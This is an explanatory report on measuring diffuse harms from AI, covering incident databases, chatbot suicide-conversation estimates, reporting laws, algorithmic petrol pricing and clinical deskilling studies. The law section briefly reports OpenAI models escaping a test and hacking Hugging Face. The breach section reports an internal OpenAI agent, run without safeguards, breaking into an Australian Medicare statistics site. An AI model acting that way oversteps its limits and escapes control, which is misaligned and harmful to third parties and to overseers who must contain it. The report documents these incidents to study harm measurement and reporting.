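Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a record compiled from press reports can be checked against a better one. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous mileage once a year, with penalties for failing to do so. These reports provide a fairly complete count of collisions and the mileage needed to calculate a collision rate.

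Abraham and colleagues found 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. They compared the monthly counts since January 2019 with the state's collision reports. The database gained at most four incidents in any of those months, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123). To allow for possible delays in newspaper coverage, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a two-month shift, was 0.199, which could still have been due to chance.

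They also sorted the months in each series into six phases, from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to a harm that is rare because safeguards work. A government could in theory respond to each phase differently, for example by starting audits when a harm expands. A given month fell in the same phase in both records 15.3% of the time.

That figure needs a comparison, because two unrelated records would sometimes agree by luck. If one record puts 20% of months in a phase and the other puts 30% there, they will coincide on that phase in about 6% of months even if they have nothing to do with each other. Adding up such coincidences over all six phases gave an expected agreement of 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the most it could have exceeded it by:

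κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This is barely above 0, the level of chance. The raters who read the 185 self-reports of harm from chatbots scored 0.52 on a similar scale.

The comparison puts the database at a slight disadvantage. It recorded no incidents in more than half of the months, while California had at least one collision every month, so the two could not agree in those months. The state also counts scraped bumpers, which no newspaper would cover. A database built from press reports could miss these and still track serious crashes fairly well, but the study did not test that separately. Still, anyone using the database to judge how often self-driving cars collided in a given month would have learned almost nothing.

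The mileage figures show why incident counts should be compared with miles driven, though less decisively than Abraham and colleagues suggest. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per million miles drifted down. The researchers attribute the incidents to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. The p-value for the downward drift was 0.274, so if the true rate had been constant, a drift at least this steep in either direction would have occurred about 27% of the time. The data are therefore only weak evidence that the cars became safer, though they don't show that the cars became more dangerous.

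The paper proposes having experts read the reports instead of relying on a statistical model. The researchers did this and identified the first incident involving Waymo in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise by 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the state's data. This is encouraging but easy to overrate, because the researchers already had that data when they read the reports. A proper test would use experts who had not seen it.

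Crashes are also among the easiest harms to track through press reports, because each has a date, a place and an identifiable company, whereas depression or poor judgment among chatbot users has none of these.

### Estimating harm from chatbot conversations about suicide

Mengesha and colleagues try to manage without a complete record by estimating harm and exposure separately. They first write a monitoring question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as the harm, and over what period. The question combines a case definition with a denominator. Their main example covers conversations in which American users seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these, each calendar year, the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

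The analyst then looks for the best available evidence, which the paper ranks in four tiers. The best is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as California's collision reports. If there is none, the analyst combines several partial sources or, if that isn't possible, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range is wider than a hundredfold, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. This rule is useful because people can otherwise take an empty database as evidence that little harm has occurred.

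Finally, the two trends together place the harm on one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep watching |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue as before |

Incident databases were little help with the self-harm question. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025, but it estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of these came from two entries, one of them about a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77, but only one case from 2024 and three from 2025 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

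So they built their estimate from other sources. They began with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, the share of them in the United States (about 18%), and ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. From these they calculated that American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million by December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to every chatbot. An average of 51 million weekly users over 2024, for instance, gives:

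51,000,000 × 0.0015 × 52 weeks ≈ 4 million conversations

They again based the share of undesirable replies on OpenAI's figures, which compare its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They assumed 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o), and 8% from October (after an update).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
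| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure tripled while harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level, so the trajectory is "mitigating". (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7.) That word can mislead, because on these figures the number of harmful conversations rose by about 1.6 million.

The estimated improvement is based entirely on OpenAI's figures. The 60% for 2024 is an assumption carried over from GPT-4o. The fall in 2025 is the difference OpenAI measured between its own models, and nobody outside the company has the conversations needed to check it. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the comparison, so the percentages may also overstate how often chatbots fail in ordinary ones. ChatGPT's share of users fell from roughly 80% to 60% over the two years, so a growing part of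 the estimate covers products from companies that had published nothing comparable. As of May 2026, Google had released no such figures for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot.

Suppose instead that ChatGPT handled about two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and improved as OpenAI reported, while every other chatbot stayed at 60%. There would then be about 5 million harmful conversations, and harm per exposure would have fallen to about 0.7 of its earlier level rather than 0.56. Harm per exposure still falls under these assumptions, but that conclusion would not hold if OpenAI had seriously mismeasured its own improvement.

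Mengesha and colleagues guess that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. In a simulation with those margins, the result was "mitigating" 58.6% of the time, "escalating" 9.8%, and too close to call in the rest. But the researchers had calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. An error in the number of users would therefore cancel out when they divide one by the other, while an error in the share of bad replies would not. The 58.6% doesn't account for this because the simulation varies harm and exposure independently.

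Even a perfect answer to this question would give only the number of bad replies, not the number of injuries. A person may come to no harm after a careless reply or die despite a kind one. The researchers think harms like this are too private and diffuse for incident reports to capture, and that measuring them will take surveys and data from the companies.

### What the reporters have in common

Some databases collect complaints about one product, such as a vaccine or a lender's software. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn something from these complaints, even when most people who are harmed never report it, by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the users.

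Suppose that women over 60 are 20% of a product's users but send 35% of the reports. They are overrepresented by a factor of 35/20, or 1.75. Either they come to harm more often than other users or they report more readily, or both. The exact relationship follows from Bayes' rule, by which a group's overrepresentation equals its chance of reporting divided by the average user's chance of reporting. Each of those chances is the chance of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harm. So:

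overrepresentation = relative risk × over-reporting

Over-reporting here means the group's reports per harm divided by the average for all users. Relative risk also has a slightly different meaning from before, since it compares the group with all users and not with people who were never exposed. Rearranging gives the result. If a group is overrepresented by at least β, and over-reports by at most b, then:

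relative risk ≥ β / b

If the older women file at most 25% more reports per harm than the average user, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning they come to harm at least 40% more often than average. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many harms went unreported.

Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who checks after each one has many chances to mistake a chance run for a real pattern. One of the paper's tests deals with this by treating each report as a bet. For every group, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the group is overrepresented by more than a factor of β. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the analyst is betting that it sends more than 20% of reports. At the setting with the largest bets, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends exactly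 20% of reports, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. A very large stake is therefore good evidence that the group sends more than 20%. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm about any of them, the stake has to reach 290 before the analyst flags a group. A group that sent half of all reports would typically reach that after about 31 reports in total.

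Dai and colleagues tried three such tests on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They replayed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. Men aged 18 to 29 were always the first group to trigger an alarm, which took 34 to 111 reports depending on the test and the value of β. The alarm would have come between 22 February and 20 April. Later studies confirmed that young men have the highest risk. The tests benefited somewhat from hindsight, because an analyst in February 2021 would first have needed a reason to look at myocarditis among hundreds of other complaints. The researchers suggest that early case studies could have provided that reason.

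Their other example used about 183,000 applications to three large American mortgage lenders in 2019. They counted it as harm when a lender refused a loan to someone whose debts were low relative to income. Nobody had reported these refusals to a database, so the researchers simulated the reporting in three ways. In the first, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In the second, everyone who was refused complained. In the third, those with the worst finances complained most.

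The researchers wanted to flag groups with a relative risk of at least 1.2. With β at 1.6, that requires b to be no higher than 1.6/1.2, or 1.33. This assumption failed in all three simulations, where the highest actual values of b were 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7, because some groups contained many applicants who complained about refusals that did not count as harm. Most of the tests still flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.5 to 2.0. But when the applicants with the worst finances complained most, one test at β = 1.6 flagged groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05.

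Raising β guards against this, but the betting test then needs more reports to raise an alarm. In the most favourable simulation, it needed an average of 638 reports at β = 1.2 and more than 16,000 at β = 1.8.

The value of b cannot be estimated from the reports alone. If a television programme about teenagers and chatbots led worried parents to file complaints, b for teenagers would jump, and so would their share of the reports. Measuring b would require surveying people who had not complained. The method also requires each group's share of the users, which for chatbots only the companies know. Its most serious limitation for diffuse harms is that it compares groups with one another. If a chatbot weakened everyone's judgment by the same amount, every group would have a relative risk of 1 and the method would not detect the harm.

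### Drug safety as a model

Many people would like AI to have the kind of reporting system that produced the vaccine reports. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, governments set up schemes, including Britain's Yellow Card scheme in 1964, for doctors to report suspected side effects. The American vaccine system also accepts reports from patients and requires them from manufacturers and health workers.

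Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose adverse event reporting for AI, in which developers and the businesses and people who use their models would submit structured reports of failures and harm. They argue that many risks depend on context and appear only after release, so testing beforehand cannot catch them. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same researchers, notes that social media companies did not have to monitor or report harm from their platforms, and policymakers learned little until there was a crisis. The brief argues that a government could start with a small reporting system and expand it over time.

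Drug regulators know the weaknesses of reporting systems well. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that the typical scheme missed 94% of side effects. Publicity about a drug brings in a burst of reports, some of them about events that happened years earlier. Each report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the event, and the reports do not include the number of people who took the drug.

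Analysts partly get around the missing denominator by comparing drugs. If 40 of 200 reports about a new drug mention liver damage, and 1,000 of 50,000 reports about all other drugs do, the shares are 20% and 2%. That tenfold difference is a good reason to begin a proper study, but it is not a relative risk. If patients reported fewer other problems with the new drug, the share of its reports mentioning liver damage would rise even if the number of cases stayed the same.

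AI systems would be harder to monitor this way. A doctor who reports a side effect can usually name the drug and the dose, but a chatbot user may not know which model produced a reply, and the model may have changed since. Even the hospital notes at Vanderbilt named ChatGPT in only about half of the cases. Investigators could not use reports that mention only "an AI chatbot" to compare models.

Incentives are another problem. Gailmard and colleagues write that a system must align the interests of those involved, but a company that looks hard for harm and reports it will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look. OpenAI published figures on suicidal conversations, and every estimate of the problem now starts from OpenAI's failures. A legal duty to report harm could reduce this disadvantage if it applied to every company and regulators checked whether companies were looking.

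These weaknesses matter less if the purpose is to raise an alarm. In the myocarditis example, a hundred imperfect reports were enough to suggest that young men were at higher risk. Doctors then measured the risk in other ways.

### What companies have to report by law

By December 2026 the European Union and a few American states had passed laws on reporting AI incidents.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Usual deadline | Status in December 2026 |
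|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and business users | Serious incidents | 15 days | Rules for these systems postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Applies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Applies |
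| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The EU's "high-risk" category covers uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, so it includes some of the most likely sources of diffuse harm. The rules for these systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

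The same amendments gave more power to the EU's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office alone will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and that it will receive serious incident reports. In November 2026, the European Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic directly how many incidents they had had and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The reports the Commission had already received were probably incomplete, since it needed to ask how many incidents there were.

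New York's law copies much of California's. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment changed the definition of a large developer to one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as in California, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The public will also be able to report incidents. IRMI, an insurance publisher, says a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It need not include how many people used the model. Illinois has since passed its own law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

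Diffuse harms mostly fall outside these laws. Article 73 of the EU Act requires a provider to report a serious incident only if it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the worked example of the teenage chatbot users, that likelihood was 17% for any one patient, so a company could honestly examine every case and report none.

The state laws set their thresholds by the size of the event. As signed in 2025, California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The chatbot in the worked example, with ten million users, would have far more than 50 victims, but not in a single incident. Critical safety incidents also include some security breaches and losses of control, but these are sudden events too. Neither SB 53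 nor the RAISE Act requires public disclosure of the reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so outside researchers could not search them for a pattern.

SB 53 has failed to cover even some sudden events. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not cover the hack because it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, when the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California was still working out how to implement the law.

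California's rules for self-driving cars suggest a better way to report diffuse harms, because they require companies to disclose total mileage as well as accidents. A similar rule for chatbots could require each company to publish, every quarter, how many people used each model, for how long, and how many conversations included a reply that met a fixed definition of dangerous. The company would not have to decide whether it had caused any harm. Outsiders could calculate the rates of dangerous replies and see whether they changed when the company released a new model.

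### Three months to report a breach

A 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows how slowly news of a harm can spread, even when the company involved has a complete record of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, an internal version of an OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

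OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email, three months after the breach. The prime minister criticised the delay, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

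| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days |

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the warning would have come almost four weeks earlier than it did. But a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened the weeks before that, which were the longest part of the delay. It also would not have made anyone read the inbox sooner or pass the message on.

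OpenAI could find this breach afterwards because running commands on someone else's server leaves a distinctive trace in an agent's logs. Engineers searching the same logs for a gradual loss of judgment among users would first have to decide what that loss looks like in a conversation.

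## Comparing people and markets with and without AI

A harm gets into an incident database only if somebody notices and reports it. Researchers can sometimes detect unreported effects by comparing what happened after people began using AI with an estimate of what would have happened without it. They can base that estimate on earlier years, similar people or businesses without AI, or a randomly chosen control group.

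### Excess words

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people died of the disease without ever taking a test. Statisticians therefore worked out how many deaths to expect from earlier years, subtracted that from the actual number, and called the difference excess deaths. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They collected the abstracts, or summaries, of 15.1 million scientific papers from 2010 to 2024 and calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect:

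expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (rise from 2021 to 2022)

If a word had become less common between 2021 and 2022, they treated the change as zero, which kept their estimates of the excess low. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts, which suggests that scientists used a language model on at least that many.

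The pandemic had also changed scientists' vocabulary, but mostly by adding nouns for new subjects, such as "remdesivir". The excess words of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives unrelated to a paper's subject, such as "underscore", so new discoveries don't explain why researchers in so many fields suddenly used them more.

Counting a single word misses every abstract that a chatbot edited without adding that word, so Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts containing at least one word from a list. They found an excess of 13.6% of abstracts using a list of 291 rare words, and 13.4% using a separate list of ten common words. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, though they could not identify which ones.

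Some abstracts would have contained the listed words anyway, and a chatbot cannot add a word that is already there. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, allow for this. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts they studied, against an expected 33%. Chatbots could have added it only to the other 67%, so:

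share edited with AI ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

Using longer word lists, they estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from that month showed signs of AI-assisted writing. The share for 2025 as a whole ranged from 28% of papers from Britain to 85% of those from South Korea.

The new figures may be somewhat too high. The formula assumes that scientists who use AI would otherwise have used the listed words as often as everyone else. But papers from countries where English is not the main language previously contained fewer of these words, and scientists in those countries now use AI the most. The researchers also had to extend the old trend by three years, during which some scientists may have picked up words that chatbots overuse and others may have learned to avoid them. A large share is still plausible, since over 70% of respondents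 to a publisher's survey in mid-2025 used AI to help them write.

This method measures exposure to AI, not harm. It counts a paper whose author asked a chatbot to correct the grammar the same as one full of invented references. To measure harm this way, researchers would need counts of the harm itself, such as invented references, including counts from before 2023. Nobody kept such records for most diffuse harms.

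### Petrol prices in Germany

Germany has a detailed record of petrol prices because the government requires stations to disclose them. Software that learns to set prices became widely available to these stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the records to measure its effect without seeing any of the software or knowing which stations had bought it.

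The researchers first had to work out which stations were using the software. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain how in a shorter article with the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they looked for sudden changes in how many times a day it changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to the local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks, they counted the station as having adopted the software. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

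They then measured each station's margin, the difference between what it pays for fuel and what it charges. They could not simply compare stations with and without the software, because a manager who buys it may have been planning to raise prices anyway. Instead, they used the share of stations of the same brand that had adopted it as what economists call an instrumental variable. If a head office helps pay for the software, all its stations become more likely to install it, regardless of local conditions. This method gives the wrong answer if the head office changed something else at the same time, for example by ordering higher prices.

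Margins rose by about 15% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and they ended up almost 40% higher than in similar places where no station had. The software probably weakened competition, because if head offices had just ordered higher prices, stations without competitors would have raised theirs too.

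After every station in a place had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Cutting prices wins no customers if the rival does the same within minutes, so neither station has much reason to try. Nobody knows whether competing stations were running the same program or different ones. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out, because a shared supplier would give regulators a single point at which to intervene, which they would lack if the programs were independent.

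The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In a 2020 draft, Assad and the same co-authors had estimated an average rise of 9%, and a rise of 28% in places with two stations that both adopted the software.

Few drivers would notice this harm. If a station used to earn 8 cents on a litre (an invented figure), a 40% rise in that margin would add €1.60 to the price of a 50-litre tank, far less than the price often moves for other reasons. The stations may not have broken any law either. Competition law in most countries prohibits companies from agreeing on prices, and a station that buys software on its own has made no such agreement.

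Later research makes the problem look harder to police but perhaps less widespread. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows mathematically that prices can come close to the monopoly level even if neither seller's program contains a threat to punish price cuts, so a regulator who searched the code for such threats might find nothing. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), many people playing competing sellers chose to hand their pricing over to a trained algorithm. The experiment produced only limited evidence that this helped sellers keep prices high, so the German result may not hold in every market.

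### Doctors who had used AI

AI could also cause a diffuse harm by weakening skills that people stop practising. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four clinics in Poland. Doctors there examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics installed AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the AI switched on automatically for some days and off for others.

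The researchers compared about three months before the AI was introduced with about three months after. The 19 experienced doctors had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations.

| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

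The researchers could not account for every other possible explanation. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The patients from the waiting lists may have had less wrong with them, and the records do not give a reason for the examination for more than a third of all the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds the time of year as a possible explanation.

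The last column of the table makes these explanations more likely. Doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although in twenty randomised trials AI had raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. A heavier workload or healthier patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that if AI dulls doctors' unaided skill, it also lowers the rate in the control group of any trial in which the same doctors work with and without it, making the AI look more useful than it is. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from their data.

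It is also unclear whether any patients came to harm. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. In a reply to letters about the study, three of the researchers wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses rather than give a definitive answer.

In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is dangerous only if nobody keeps up the old skill. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off. A hospital could start these before it knows why detection fell, or even whether AI was responsible.

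A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no difference between this group's first and last rates.

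This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. All the doctors went through the stages in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden a decline. Because of chance variation, the experienced doctors' figures are also consistent with a fall of up to about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly choose which doctors get the AI, then test all of them without it.

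### A month of ChatGPT

Random assignment deals with confounding because chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should differ only by luck. In the best-known randomised trial of chatbot use, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

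They randomly assigned these people to nine groups. A third of them typed, a third spoke to a version with a neutral voice, and a third spoke to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. Within each third, some people talked about whatever they liked, some got a personal topic every day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), time spent with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the person's life (1 to 5).

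The table shows some of the differences they reported in March 2025, after adjusting for people's earlier scores and time spent with the chatbot.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

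These differences are tiny and hard to trust because of how the researchers calculated them. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, while those who typed spent 4.4. Comparing people who each spent six minutes therefore means comparing average voice users with unusually keen typists, so the groups are no longer alike in the way random assignment made them. In a revised version of the paper, the same team reported that the group people were assigned to had no significant effect.

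The finding that attracted most attention was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But people chose how long to talk, so this part of the trial was observational, and someone whose month is going badly may well talk to a chatbot more. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the two questions that the researchers registered in advance, which were about voices and topics, not time.

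Across all the groups, people became slightly less lonely during the month and also spent slightly less time with others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain both. People also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for less than half an hour, whereas the patients with delusions had often talked to a chatbot for much of the night.

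In December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released a larger trial, with more than 3,000 participants, that varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people became more attached to the versions that sought a relationship, but using a chatbot had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. Both trials lasted only about a month, so neither could show the effects of a year of use.

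### How many people a trial needs

Average scores on a questionnaire can reveal a small change in a few hundred people. Far more people are needed to detect a rise in something rare, such as a new diagnosis of depression. The usual formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the exposure and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose that a chatbot raises the yearly rate of depression from 1.0% to 1.1%:

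n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0109) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000

The trial would need about 326,000 people, more than 300 times as many as Fang and colleagues had. If they had split their 981 participants into one group with a chatbot and one without, the smallest rise they could have reliably detected would have been from 1% to nearly 4%.

The difference between the rates is squared in the formula, so an effect half as large takes about four times as many people to detect. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% would take about 43,000 people in each group. The earlier example of 20,000 teenagers was therefore too small to establish its result. Its relative risk was 1.2 among both the lonely and the less lonely, but if the chatbot had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time.

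A trial with a thousand participants that finds no effect on such a rare outcome has ruled out only a large effect. AI companies could run trials of the necessary size, since 326,000 people were only 0.04% of ChatGPT's users when it had 800 million a week. But a company's logs do not record who becomes depressed, so it would have to ask participants for consent and follow up with questionnaires, and many would drop out over a year. Independent researchers would also need the company's cooperation to assign people to different versions of its product.

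### When nobody is unexposed

The calculation assumes that the treatment doesn't affect people in the control group. Parikh and colleagues explain that this assumption often fails for AI because one person's use can change what happens to others. Statisticians call this interference.

The proposed study of teenage depression would measure chatbot use through self-reports and phone logs, and adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. A boy in this study might never open a chatbot, but his friends now spend their evenings talking to theirs instead of to him, and the algorithm that selects his news feed has learned from his friends' clicks. He has a good deal of ambient exposure despite having no personal exposure. If he became depressed, the study would count him as a case among the unexposed.

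Cases like his also increase the number of people a study needs. If interference raised the rate among non-users from 1.0% to 1.05%, while the rate among users was 1.1%, researchers would see only half the real difference. They would need about 670,000 people in each group instead of 163,000.

Adjusting for friendships could also hide part of the harm. If chatbots cause depression partly by weakening friendships, researchers who compare only teenagers with equally strong friendships at the end of the year will leave that part of the harm out of their estimate. They should instead compare teenagers whose friendships were equally strong at the beginning of the year.

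The German petrol stations show how badly interference can mislead a trial. Suppose a government had tested the pricing software by giving it to one randomly chosen station in each two-station town. Margins in such towns rose only when both stations had the software, so the trial would have found no effect. The government might then have approved the software for everyone, and margins would have risen.

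Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole towns or schools to a treatment, so that most of the people who affect one another are in the same group. But pupils at one school tend to resemble each other, so each additional pupil adds less information. The number of people has to increase by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more than strangers to 1 for identical. With 200 pupils per school and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 3. To detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, researchers would need about 490,000 pupils in each group, from some 2,400 schools. Even that would not stop teenagers from meeting pupils of other schools online.

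The treatment can change during a study too. A teenager who used ChatGPT throughout 2025 would have talked to GPT-4o, to the overly flattering update that OpenAI withdrew that spring, and later to GPT-5. By the time a study of that year came out, most people would no longer be using the products it described.

In some areas it may already be too late to find an unexposed group. If nine in ten biomedical papers show signs of AI-assisted writing, the remaining tenth are a poor control group, because the researchers who wrote them are unusual and have been reading the AI-assisted ones.

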